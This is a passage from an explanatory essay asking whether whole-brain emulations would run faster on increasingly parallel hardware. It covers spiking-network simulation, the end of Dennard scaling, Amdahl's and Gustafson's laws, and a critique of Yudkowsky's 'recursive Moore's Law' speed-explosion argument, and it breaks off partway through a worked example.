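# Would whole-brain emulations run faster as computers become more parallel?

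## What is a brain emulation, and how do computers improve now that clock speeds have levelled off?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one for a human or any other mammal. An emulated person's speed of thought would depend on the hardware, and a fast enough machine might fit a year of thought into a month. But that speed might not keep rising as computers improve. Until the mid-2000s, each generation of chips did everything faster than the last. Since then, chips have improved mainly by doing more things at once, which doesn't speed up some tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, assumed in 2008 that emulations would still speed up because brains are highly parallel. Whether he was right depends on how a simulation computes each moment of brain activity from the one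 before, and on which parts of a computer are still improving.

The formal framework for brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation*, by the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) summarises the procedure as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, then using the scan to build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Because the people doing this would be copying the brain, they would not necessarily have to understand how it works.

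Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a small worm and a fruit fly. They have mapped only about one cubic millimetre of human brain at that resolution, and have fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample. The best speed measurements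 therefore come from simulations of generic brain tissue rather than from emulations of a particular person's brain.

### How a simulated brain moves through time

A program that simulates a brain chops time into steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, and works out the state of every neuron at the end of one step before it starts on the next. In the simplest models in wide use a neuron is little more than a single voltage. Pulses from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and in between it leaks back towards a resting value. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires: it sends a pulse of its own (a spike) to every neuron it connects to, and its voltage resets. The leak follows the equation

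τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest)

where V is the voltage and τ is the time in which the excess over the resting value shrinks to a little over a third. With τ at 10 milliseconds, a common choice, one step removes about 1% of the excess. That is a multiplication or two per neuron, which is trivial for any processor.

Most of the computation goes into handling spikes. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide each cycle of their simulation into four phases. First, every processor core updates its own neurons and records which ones fired. The cores then pack the identities of those neurons into compact lists, and in the third phase they send the lists to the cores that store the relevant connections. In the final phase, delivery, each receiving core looks up the synapses (the connections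 from a firing neuron to its targets) and adds each one's strength to a buffer for the target neuron. Because spikes take time to travel, the buffer has a slot for each of the coming steps. A spike with a delay of 1.5 milliseconds goes into the slot fifteen steps ahead and has no effect until the simulation reaches that step.

Their test case is a standard benchmark, a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The program draws the individual connections at random, using statistics from rats and cats, so the model doesn't reproduce any particular animal's cortex. The neurons fire 3.2 times a second on average, so only about 25 fire in any one step. Each has around 3,880 synapses, so a step takes about 96,000 additions, and a computer with enough cores could do nearly all of them at the same time. But however many cores it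 has, it can't start step 501 until it finishes step 500, because the spikes in one step help determine which neurons fire in the next.

The cores don't always have to exchange spikes at every step. If every spike takes at least one millisecond to arrive, for example, they can work through ten steps on their own between exchanges. In the benchmark the shortest delay is a single step, so the cores have to exchange spikes 10,000 times for every second of brain time. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) says that delays over longer distances in the brain are often ten times the length of a step. It also explains why many simulators update neurons at every step but update a synapse only when a spike comes through it. A neuron with 10,000 incoming synapses receives a spike about every 0.03 milliseconds, so it needs updating at every step, whereas any one of its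 synapses carries only a few spikes a second.

Three properties of a computer matter for this kind of work. *Parallel capacity* is how many operations the hardware can do at the same time, and it helps with the additions inside a step. *Serial speed* is how quickly a processor completes steps that must follow one another. *Latency* is the delay before even a small message from one processor reaches another, and it occurs each time the simulation exchanges spikes. Engineers also use "latency" for the time a processor waits for data it has requested from memory.

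The *speed factor* of a simulation is the number of seconds of brain time it simulates per second of calendar time. At a speed factor of 1, it runs as fast as living tissue. (Neuroscientists usually quote the reciprocal, the real-time factor, for which lower is better.) Schöfmann and colleagues reached a speed factor of 22.7 on four chips, so fifteen minutes of brain time took about forty seconds. Their simulation ran 227,000 steps per calendar second, or one every 4.4 microseconds. The chips run at 1.85 gigahertz, or 1.85 billion clock cycles a second, so all four phases of a step have to finish within about 8,000 cycles.

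Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructive community race*, their review of results on the same benchmark, that speed in this sense is easy to confuse with speedup. Speedup is the time a job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many, so a simulation can have a speedup of a thousand and still run slower than a brain.

### Moore's Law and the end of rising clock speeds

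In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. This observation, known as Moore's Law, is about how many transistors fit on a chip at an acceptable cost. It has held up rather well. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of November 1971, had 2,300 transistors (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, *CPU DB*). Nvidia's GB202, a graphics chip of 2025, has 92.2 billion. That is about 25 doublings in 53 years, or one every 2.1 years, although Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said in late 2023 that a doubling was taking closer to three years.

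People often use the name "Moore's law" for other trends that used to accompany the growth in transistor counts. One is clock speed, which stopped rising with the transistor count twenty years ago. Another is the price of an operation. The cost of computing equipment, adjusted for quality, fell by about 16% a year between 1959 and 2009, but by only 2% a year from 2010 to 2013. *NOVA* (2026) reports that cost improvements in main memory (DRAM, the chips that hold whatever a processor is not currently using) have slowed significantly as the cells approach physical limits. Total computing power also depends on how many chips people buy, so it can grow quickly even in years when chips don't improve.

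Clock speeds rose for so long because smaller transistors switch faster, and because for about thirty years a chip full of smaller transistors ran no hotter. Robert Dennard of IBM showed in 1974 why the heat would not rise. The power a transistor draws is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, the charge it has to move per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If every dimension and the voltage are reduced to 0.7 of their former values, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. The energy of one switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7², about a third, and each transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, so the power per transistor roughly halves. The chip therefore gives off the same heat as before, while its clock runs 40% faster. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and while it lasted, each new generation of chips increased both serial speed and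 parallel capacity.

It broke down because the voltage could not keep falling. Lower voltages need transistors that turn on more easily, and such transistors leak current when they are supposed to be off. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrink reduces the energy per switch only to 0.7 of its previous value. A 40% faster clock then returns the power per transistor to its previous level, so twice as many transistors produce twice the heat. Even at the same clock speed, heat rises by 40% per generation. Senk and colleagues date the breakdown to after the 65-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2006. Designers responded by holding clock speeds roughly level and using the additional transistors for more cores, each a processor in its own right.

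| Chip | Year | Cores | Clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 1 | 0.00074 |
| Intel Pentium 4 570J | 2004 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Intel Xeon E5-2680 v3 | 2014 | 12 | 2.5 |
| AMD EPYC 7702 | 2019 | 64 | 2.0 |
| Graphcore Bow IPU | 2022 | 1,472 | 1.85 |

The last three chips in the table have all run the cortical benchmark. The core counts are not strictly comparable, because a core on the Graphcore chip, designed for machine learning, is much simpler than a core on the AMD chip. The clock speeds are base rates, and some desktop processors run faster. Intel's Core i9-14900KS of 2024 reaches 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. Even that is a gain of only about 60% in twenty years, whereas clock speeds rose more than five-thousandfold in the thirty-three years before.

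Serial speed has kept rising slowly without faster clocks, because designers have found ways to finish more instructions per cycle and keep more data close to the core. Single-core performance grew by 52% a year between 1986 and 2003, by 23% a year until 2011, and by about 7% a year from then until 2018. At 7% a year, it takes ten years to double. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025), a blog post, plots 9,161 results on a standard processor benchmark for 2017 to 2024 and shows performance still rising while clock speeds stay flat.

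### What still improves

If only the number of transistors mattered, a brain simulation should speed up in proportion to that number, provided its code can use the added parallelism. Senk and colleagues tested this on the cortical benchmark. For ordinary processors and graphics chips, they found that the speed factor rose roughly as the inverse square of the chip generation's nominal feature size, as the argument predicts. For example, the GeNN simulator's speed factor rose from 0.54 on a 12-nanometre graphics chip in 2018 to 3.7 on a 5-nanometre one in 2023. This was a 6.8-fold gain, compared with the 5.8-fold gain predicted from the square of 12/5.

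This is some evidence that emulations would gain from parallel hardware, but it has three limitations. The software changed between the two runs as well as the chip. Graphics chips also started with low clock speeds that could still be raised, from about 1.5 to 2.5 gigahertz for this pair, so part of the gain came from faster clocks. And unlike a mammal's brain, the benchmark is small enough to fit on one graphics card, which avoids the problem of sending spikes between machines.

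Energy per operation has also fallen, though more slowly since 2000. Computations per joule doubled about every year and a half until then, and about every 2.6 years afterwards, according to figures that run to the mid-2010s. The energy efficiency of brain simulation has improved faster lately because the software was at first poorly matched to the hardware. In 2018 ordinary processors used between 6 and 10 microjoules to deliver one spike across one synapse. By 2023 a graphics chip needed 0.074 microjoules. Schöfmann and colleagues report 0.013, though they counted only the power used by the chips, whereas some of the older figures cover the whole machine.

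Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, also keeps growing. *The Future of Memory* (2025) gives 358 gigabits per second for a current server memory module. Processors now use twelve modules instead of eight, for a total of 4.3 terabits per second. But the number of cores per processor has grown at least as fast, and bandwidth per core has been flat since 2018. Accelerators get more bandwidth from stacks of memory chips inside the processor's package, which have 1,024 connecting pins per stack, compared with 288 for an ordinary module. *Performance and Energy Benefits of MRDIMMs* (2026) measured up to 41.3% more sustained bandwidth from a recent type of server module than from the older type, with somewhat lower latency on the machine tested.

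Most of this progress is itself a kind of parallelism. *RoMe* (2025) describes how memory makers achieved it. The rate at which a chip sends data out has risen steadily, while the frequency of its storage array has grown only modestly, because a faster array takes a lot of energy and chip area. So the makers fetch more data per access, or alternate between groups of storage banks while each bank runs at its old rate. Both methods deliver more data per second without making the first data arrive much sooner.

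Computers have improved least in latency. To read from a DRAM chip, the controller must first open a row of cells and wait. The rated wait is 13.5 nanoseconds for the module that *EasyDRAM* (2025) examines, although every row in the module worked with a shorter one. This wait is only one part of a full access. At a speed factor of 1, the computer has 100 microseconds for each step, so these delays are not a problem. At a speed factor of 1,000, it has 100 nanoseconds, enough to open about seven rows one after another.

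Memory on the processor chip itself is faster. A core on the Graphcore chip can access its own memory in six cycles, or about 3 nanoseconds, but that memory holds only 624 kilobytes. Schöfmann and colleagues needed four chips to fit a simulation of one square millimetre of cortex. Buying more chips adds capacity, but spikes then have to travel to more chips.

Networks have the same problem. One explanation, given on the web page *Dennard scaling*, is that the switches that pass messages between machines are processors too, so the delay through a switch stopped shrinking when processors stopped getting faster. Good figures on the trend are scarce, but the cortical benchmark gives some idea of the size of the delay. In 2023 neuroAIx, a purpose-built cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips, ran the benchmark at a speed factor of 20, which allows 5 microseconds per step for everything. Senk and colleagues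 note that software on ordinary processors takes longer than that just to pass the spikes between machines. Some of the delay in ordinary clusters must therefore come from their design, and better networks could remove it, but that improvement would happen only once rather than every two years.

For simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. One can buy more of both. But for an emulation that has to run faster than a biological brain, the hard part will be latency, which is difficult to reduce by adding hardware. A second cable between two machines, for example, doubles the bandwidth but leaves the latency unchanged.

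### One emulation faster, or more emulations at once

Computer scientists measure the benefit of adding processors in two ways. *Strong scaling* is how much faster a program solves a problem of fixed size when processors are added. *Weak scaling* is how well the running time holds steady when the problem and the number of processors grow together. A program may have poor strong scaling but very good weak scaling.

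Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, supplied the argument behind strong scaling in 1967. Suppose that a share s of a job is serial, so that only one processor can work on it at a time, while the rest divides evenly among N processors. Then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

and however large N becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/s. Take an invented emulation that needs 100 seconds of computing on one processor for each second of brain time, of which 1 second is serial. With 99 processors the other 99 seconds of work take 1 second, the total is 2 seconds, and the speed factor is 0.5. Ten times as many processors bring the total down to 1.1 seconds and the speed factor up to 0.91. With 9,900 processors it is 0.99. This emulation will never quite think as fast as a living person, whatever its owner spends on processors of the same kind.

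John Gustafson, at Sandia National Laboratories, objected in 1988 that people with bigger computers seldom run the same job on them. They run a bigger one. He held the running time fixed and let the parallel part of the work grow with the machine. If s′ is the share of its time that the *parallel* machine spends on serial work, then

speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

which has no ceiling. In the example, 99 processors spend 1 second out of 2 on the serial part, so s′ is 0.5 and the speedup is 0.5 + 49.5 = 50, the same as Amdahl's formula gives. The two laws do not conflict, although s and s′ look alike and are easy to confuse (here one is 1% and the other 50%). They part company when the machine grows. Give it 990 processors and ten times the parallel work, and it still finishes in 2 seconds. Gustafson's formula now gives a speedup of 495.5, where Amdahl's gives 91 for the original job.

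For emulations, the additional work could be a larger brain or more brains. Separate emulations are the easiest case, because they need not exchange spikes with one another and their serial parts can run at the same time. The owner of those 990 processors could use them all for one emulation, at a speed factor of 0.91, or run ten emulations on 99 processors each, at a speed factor of 0.5. The ten emulations would together produce 5 seconds of brain time per calendar second, compared with 0.91 for the single emulation, but each would run no faster than before. Amdahl's law therefore applies to how fast a single emulation can run, and Gustafson's law to how much emulated thinking a growing stock of hardware can support.

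Amdahl's formula is, if anything, too optimistic. It leaves out the time processors spend communicating, so it implies that adding a processor never slows a program down. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four chips to eight on the cortical benchmark, the best speed factor they could get fell from 22.7 to 15.6.

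## Why did anyone expect emulations to speed up with Moore's Law?

The expectation came from a thought experiment about research rather than from work on brain simulation. If the people who design computers ran on computers themselves, each new generation of machines would let them think faster, and the next generation would arrive sooner. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this loop the speed explosion. He starts from the observation that processing speed doubles at regular intervals, say every two years, and supposes that human-level artificial intelligence takes over the design of processors. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and the doublings converge on a limit a few years away.

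*Subjective time* is time as the designers in this loop experience it, and *calendar time* is time as anyone outside measures it. A designer with a speed factor of 4 does two subjective years of work in six calendar months.

Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from the better-known intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. In an intelligence explosion, machines that are better than humans at designing machines design better ones, which then design still better ones. Either explosion could happen without the other, though Chalmers thinks they would work well together. If a machine could build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent within two subjective years, and every successor could do the same, there would be infinitely many generations within four calendar years, though he adds that the laws of physics would stop this at some point.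 Only the speed explosion matters for emulations. Running an emulation of a mediocre engineer 100 times faster would give the engineer more time to work but wouldn't make them a better engineer.

By 2010 the opening observation was out of date. Parallel capacity was the main thing still growing at roughly the old pace, so the loop now depended on using that capacity to make thought faster. Only some earlier versions of the argument had needed that step.

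### From Solomonoff to "recursive Moore's Law"

Chalmers credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then

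dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A to 0.173, so that the human community on its own would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because growth is proportional to c², the community reaches infinite size on a particular date. If growth were proportional to c, the community would grow exponentially but remain finite. Solomonoff put the date about eleven years away for R = 0.1 and about twenty-one and a half years away for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a tenth doesn't double the wait. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years.

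In this model, cheaper computing buys more researchers, each presumably working at the same pace as before. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff also discusses a "population explosion", and that name seems to fit the equations better than the other one. Parallel hardware suits this kind of growth because more processors can run more researchers side by side, which is weak scaling. Solomonoff expected large parallel machines to be the cheapest way to match a brain's capacity.

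In a 1996 web essay, "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky proposed that computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work. Once the researchers are machines of human ability, each doubling also speeds up their thinking, so the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the series adds up to four years. That November he made the same argument, under the name "recursive Moore's Law", on the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. The economist Robin Hanson asked why doublings should follow subjective years; Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, also pointed out that computer power is not the same as smartness. Leitl (1996), in the same thread, denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and he expected the next jump only when massively parallel machines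 became mainstream. He was several years too early, but growth did eventually come from parallelism.

Two years later, in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) called Yudkowsky's essay the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he disagreed with it. As far as he knew, hardware progress had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on it, and he didn't think that doubling that number next year would double the pace. Because this objection is about adding researchers, it applies directly to Solomonoff's second equation, but it applies to Yudkowsky's version only if a researcher who thinks twice as fast contributes no more than two researchers.

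Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback. He found it implausible as a scenario because nothing justified an endless series of doublings and because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. Hanson (1998) answered that it was still by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages.

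### Engineers who run on their own chips

Clock speeds had been level for about four years when Yudkowsky returned to the loop in December 2008, this time with emulated people as the researchers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with a financial example to distinguish a process that improves itself once from one that keeps reinvesting its gains. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him annually. His income rises by half a percent and stays there. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings grow as e^(0.04t), where t is in years. Yudkowsky's test for telling such cases apart is to add money to the system and see whether its later growth changes.

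Yudkowsky compared chip engineers who merely *use* computers to the man with one bond, because he thought much better or much worse machines would change the pace of Moore's Law only slightly. A former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments. Sullivan (1998) had raised a similar objection in the thread that Hanson started, saying that chips already help to design faster chips. Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers and everyone else on the planet *ran on* the chips the engineers' factories made, so that customers and investors would keep up with the engineers.

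For living engineers, he writes Moore's Law as

s = R(t) = e^t

where s is the speed of computers, t is calendar time, and R is the "research curve" that relates the two. The units are chosen to keep constants out of the way. Living engineers get one year of thinking done per calendar year, so the historical record fits two hypotheses equally well: that computers improve with the passing of calendar years, or that they improve with years of thought and work. Yudkowsky prefers the latter on causal grounds. It is the engineers' work that improves chips, and the Earth's trips around the Sun have nothing to do with it. He therefore replaces t with y, the total subjective time that has gone by, which gives s = e^y. But if the engineers run on these chips, s is also the rate at which they accumulate subjective time. So

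dy/dt = s = e^y

To solve this, move everything containing y to one side, e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrate. The result is −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, the bracketed term shrinks to zero and y grows without limit. The speed of thought is the slope of this curve, 1/(C − t), so it also goes to infinity as t approaches C.

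Yudkowsky also describes the loop in steps, with a doubling time of eighteen months. Computers double in speed after eighteen calendar months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so their next eighteen subjective months take nine calendar months, the following ones take four and a half, and

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

With y in months and speed doubling every eighteen months of y, the equation becomes dy/dt = 2^(y/18). Starting from a speed factor of 1, speed becomes infinite after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. This is sooner than in the stepwise version because the engineers benefit from each small improvement as they make it, instead of waiting for a finished generation of chips. The first doubling therefore takes only thirteen months.

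| Speed factor reached | In steps (calendar months) | Continuously (calendar months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 64 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| Infinity | 36 | 26.0 |

Real chips arrive in generations, so the stepwise figures are probably the fairer ones. Yudkowsky acknowledges that neither column can stay accurate indefinitely, because known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time. He answers that R need not be exponential. One can draw whatever curve one expects computer progress to follow in a world of living engineers, then convert it with dy/dt = R(y). If computers improved only linearly with research, for example, the emulated engineers would get exponential growth, as with the reinvested bonds, and computing speed would never become infinite.

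He also considers a stagnation in which chips make no progress between subjective 2020 and subjective 2030. The engineers would experience ten years, but the calendar time would be ten years divided by their speed factor. If they had started at a factor of 1 in 2008 and doubled it every eighteen subjective months, it would be 256 by subjective 2020, and the stagnation would last about two weeks of calendar time.

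Finally, Yudkowsky applies the test from the bond story. He imagines giving the emulated engineers chips from six doublings ahead, without the knowledge needed to make them. Six doublings multiply speed by 2⁶, or 64. The engineers might notice only that the planets had slowed down in the sky, but progress would be 64 times faster by the calendar. In the continuous version, a wait of 26 months would shrink to about twelve days. This is what he means by a strong feedback loop, and the exercise was meant to contrast these engineers with ones who only use computers.

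A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin, evidently Hanson, called the model "extremely stark" and complained that it left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models.

### The assumption about parallelism

All of this assumes that emulations run faster on newer chips, but in 2008 new chips mostly added cores rather than speed. Yudkowsky argued in a single sentence that emulations could still speed up because human brains are already highly parallel, provided that "the uploads aren't yet being run on a fully parallelized machine". Their serial speed would then rise with Moore's Law.

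For that to work, three things have to be true:

- A brain does most of its work in parallel.
- The machine running the emulation isn't yet exploiting all of that parallelism.
- Whoever controls the added capacity gives it to the same emulation, and doesn't start another one.

The claim that brains do much of their work in parallel is well supported. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience. Neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. If a task takes billions of operations, the brain must do most of them in parallel. A simulation uses much shorter time steps, but most of the work within each step can still be done in parallel.

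The assumption about the machine may hold only for a time, because it describes hardware that is not yet as parallel as it could be. Each generation of parallel chips would use up some of the remaining parallelism. Once a machine does everything in parallel that it can, adding processors no longer makes the engineers faster, even though Moore's Law continues. The equation leaves out this limit. It also requires speed to *double*, not just rise, whenever capacity doubles. Under Amdahl's law, any serial share of the work makes the gain smaller than that.

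Yudkowsky doesn't state the condition about who gets the added capacity, but his argument needs it. Near the end of the post, he mentions the effects that Hanson prefers to analyse, in which cheaper computing lets people create new researchers, and adds that one might pay more for researchers who are twice as fast. He wrote that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. If that is right, producing more engineers at a constant speed might still create a loop, but it would be much weaker than the one in his equation.

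All three conditions are needed for the first half of the equation dy/dt = s = e^y, which is true only if s is the speed at which a person thinks. The second half, s = e^y, could be true of any measure of computing that grows exponentially with research, including the number of cores on a chip. The test with chips from six doublings ahead also relies on s being the speed of thought. If those chips had the same serial speed and 64 times as many cores, and the emulations couldn't use the extra cores, the planets would still appear to the emulations to move at their usual pace.

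A commenter called GenericThinker pointed out that Moore's Law is about the number of transistors, and that more transistors make a computer faster only if its architecture can take advantage of them. Another commenter wrote that the standard form of the law isn't about speed, and asked Yudkowsky to define the variant he was using. Yudkowsky told a commenter named Pearson that there are many Moore's Laws, for disk space, memory bandwidth and so on, and that he was using the name for "the whole exponential bucket".

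The reply is fair as a point about terminology, but it doesn't justify the equation, because the trends grouped under Moore's Law were no longer improving at the same rate. An emulation needs several of them at once, and the slowest to improve, probably latency, could limit its speed. The argument therefore still depends on the sentence about parallelism.

Yudkowsky also assumed that robotics would stay on the same curve as chips, so that fast engineers would have fast hands and instruments. If hands and instruments were the bottleneck, he would replace R in the equation with their own, presumably slower, research curve. He also assumed that the technology behind Moore's Law had not yet reached physical limits.

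He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and not even very interesting, since it dealt with faster minds and avoided the harder question of smarter ones. Somebody would be bound to try making the emulations more intelligent, and he couldn't say how a whole civilisation would come to be running on chips. His sentence about parallelism is therefore an assumption that lets the illustration proceed. He didn't need measurements to support it for that purpose, and gave none, but anyone using the loop as a forecast would need them.

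### Yudkowsky's view by 2013

Yudkowsky says that at seventeen he used to ask what happens when computing speeds double every eighteen months and computers are doing the research. By 2013 he no longer thought that Moore's Law would matter much, and he expected most gains to come from better algorithms. He also expected an artificial intelligence that needed more computing power to spread onto existing hardware, because waiting for a factory to produce the next generation of chips is so slow that it would make sense only after every other option had run out.

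He had also changed what he was measuring. He now argued that the useful quantity is "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another, each depending on the last. A 2013 processor could fit about 10¹⁴ of them into a day. In a footnote he says that the figure for 2008 would be almost the same, because the trend in serial depth has "almost completely broken down", and that even Intel's new factories had barely raised serial speeds since 2004. By his later account, then, the relevant trend had already nearly stopped when he published the equation.

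Sensors and manipulators also tend to improve more slowly than computers, so if computer-based researchers alone drove Moore's Law, they would soon be waiting for slow robot hands to finish their experiments. He thought investment would shift to faster hands once they became the limit, because most laboratories still close at night and so must be shorter of researchers' time than of instruments. Even with that investment, building faster hands would take longer than rewriting software.

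Yudkowsky kept a weaker form of the assumption about parallelism. He found it extremely plausible that an artificial intelligence designed by humans would start out doing far more of its work in sequence than it had to. Better algorithms or more hardware could then shorten the sequences and speed up its thinking enormously, either gradually or all at once. He was writing about designed minds, and there may be less to rearrange in an emulation, which copies its organisation from a brain. A one-time gain would also do little to sustain the loop, because dy/dt = e^y requires the researchers' speed to double again after every eighteen months of thought.

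## When does adding processors make a single emulation faster?

Yudkowsky's equation holds only if an emulation's speed doubles every time parallel capacity doubles. A simple formula shows how close an emulation can come to that, and for how long.

### The running time of one brain second

Let r be the number of calendar seconds a computer takes to simulate one second of brain time, so that the speed factor is 1/r. Then, roughly,

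r = W/(P·s) + d/(s·h) + L/δ

The *work term*, W/(P·s), is the only term in the formula that includes P, the number of processors. W is the number of operations needed to emulate one second of brain time, and s is the number of operations each processor completes per second. If the processors share the work equally, each does W/P operations, which takes W/(P·s) seconds.

d/(s·h) is the *chain term*. Within a time step, some operations need the results of others. The program has to finish adding up a neuron's inputs before it can update the voltage, and it has to update the voltage before it can check whether the neuron fires. If the longest chain of this kind has d operations, a step takes at least d/s seconds on any number of processors. A brain second contains 1/h steps of length h, which gives d/(s·h).

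L/δ is the *latency term*. L is the latency of a message between machines, and δ is the shortest delay, in brain time, of any signal between neurons on different machines. The machines have to exchange spikes 1/δ times per brain second, and each exchange takes L.

The chain and latency terms add up to the *serial floor*, the calendar time per brain second that would remain with infinitely many processors. The emulation's maximum speed factor is one divided by this floor. Once the work term is well below the floor, the emulation is in *saturation*, and adding processors barely increases its speed. This is Amdahl's law with the serial part split into computing and communication.

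The formula counts the d operations of the longest chain twice, because they are also part of W. This can overstate the computing time by at most a factor of two, and it doesn't affect the ceiling.

*Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) presents a far more detailed model, which tracks processor cycles and memory transfers for three published models of brain tissue. It has the same basic structure, in which all machines compute on their own, then stop once per δ to exchange spikes.

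### Why spikes can wait

Each machine can compute on its own for a time δ because no spike from another machine can take effect sooner. *Efficient communication in distributed simulations of spiking neuronal networks with gap junctions* (Jordan, Helias and colleagues, 2020) describes the neurons as decoupled for that long. The cortical simulation in *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) has a shortest delay of 1 millisecond and exchanges spikes at that interval.

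Cremonesi and Schürmann call the number of steps per exchange, δ/h, the coupling ratio. It is 1 in one of their three models and in the cortical benchmark. Exchanging data after every step also slows the computation itself. According to *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021), a processor that runs only one step between exchanges can't make good use of the input data in its cache (the small, fast memory next to the core), because communication and spike delivery follow immediately.

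Programmers have some control over δ. If they put neurons joined by very short connections on the same machine, only connections with longer delays run between machines. This gets harder as more machines are added and each holds fewer neurons.

Gap junctions, channels that join two neurons directly, have no delay to exploit because each neuron's voltage continuously affects the other's. *Using ODE waveform-relaxation methods to efficiently include gap junctions* (2021) applies a method that still lets machines exchange data infrequently, though Jordan and colleagues note that gap junctions seem at first to be incompatible with this. Each machine computes a whole interval using a guess at the voltages elsewhere, the machines exchange the resulting voltage curves, and they repeat the interval until the curves stop changing. Every repetition requires another exchange, so gap junctions between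 machines would make the latency term several times larger.

The formula adds the latency term to the others because it assumes that machines stop computing while spikes are in transit, but they can keep computing. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster communication for brain simulations, describes a simulator, MONET, that exchanges spikes twice per δ. While MONET computes one half of the interval, it sends the spikes from the previous half, which no neuron needs until the next half begins. Another simulator, CORTEX, reserves a thread on each machine for communication. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes sending urgent spikes at full speed and using the biological delays to overlap communication with computing.

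With perfect overlap, r is the larger of the computing time and the communication time, instead of their sum. The larger is always at least half the sum, so overlap can at most double the speed. Overlap also can't reduce r below L/δ, because a signal with a delay of δ in brain time must arrive within δ·r of calendar time, and the message takes L.

Feng and colleagues try to escape that limit by letting machines continue without waiting for every spike. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the target neuron to a saved earlier state and recomputes it from there. If the neuron turns out not to have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike", which subtracts the mistaken spike from its targets' inputs. This lengthens δ but increases W, so it helps only as long as late spikes seldom change which neurons fire. Together with other improvements to communication, this method made their simulation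 of a marmoset brain up to 1.4 times faster than CORTEX.

### A worked example

The following figures are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates for a human brain.

- W = 10¹⁸ operations per brain second
- s = 10⁹ operations per second on each processor
- d = 1,000 operations in the longest chain
- h = 0.1 milliseconds per step
- L = 1 microsecond per exchange
- δ = 1 millisecond between exchanges

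The latency at least is realistic for a single message, since Cremonesi and Schürmann measured 1.54 microseconds on a supercomputer network.

A chain of 1,000 operations takes 1 microsecond. A brain second has 10,000 steps, so the chain term is 0.01 seconds. It also has 1,000 exchanges of 1 microsecond each, so the latency term is 0.001 seconds. The serial floor is therefore 0.011 seconds, and the highest possible speed factor is 1/0.011, or about 91.

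To run in real time, the emulation needs r = 1, which leaves 0.989 seconds for the work term. Finishing the work in that time takes 10¹⁸/(0.989 × 10⁹), or just over 10⁹, processors. The table starts from that number and keeps doubling it.

| Doublings | Processors | Work term (seconds) | Speed factor | If speed doubled every time |
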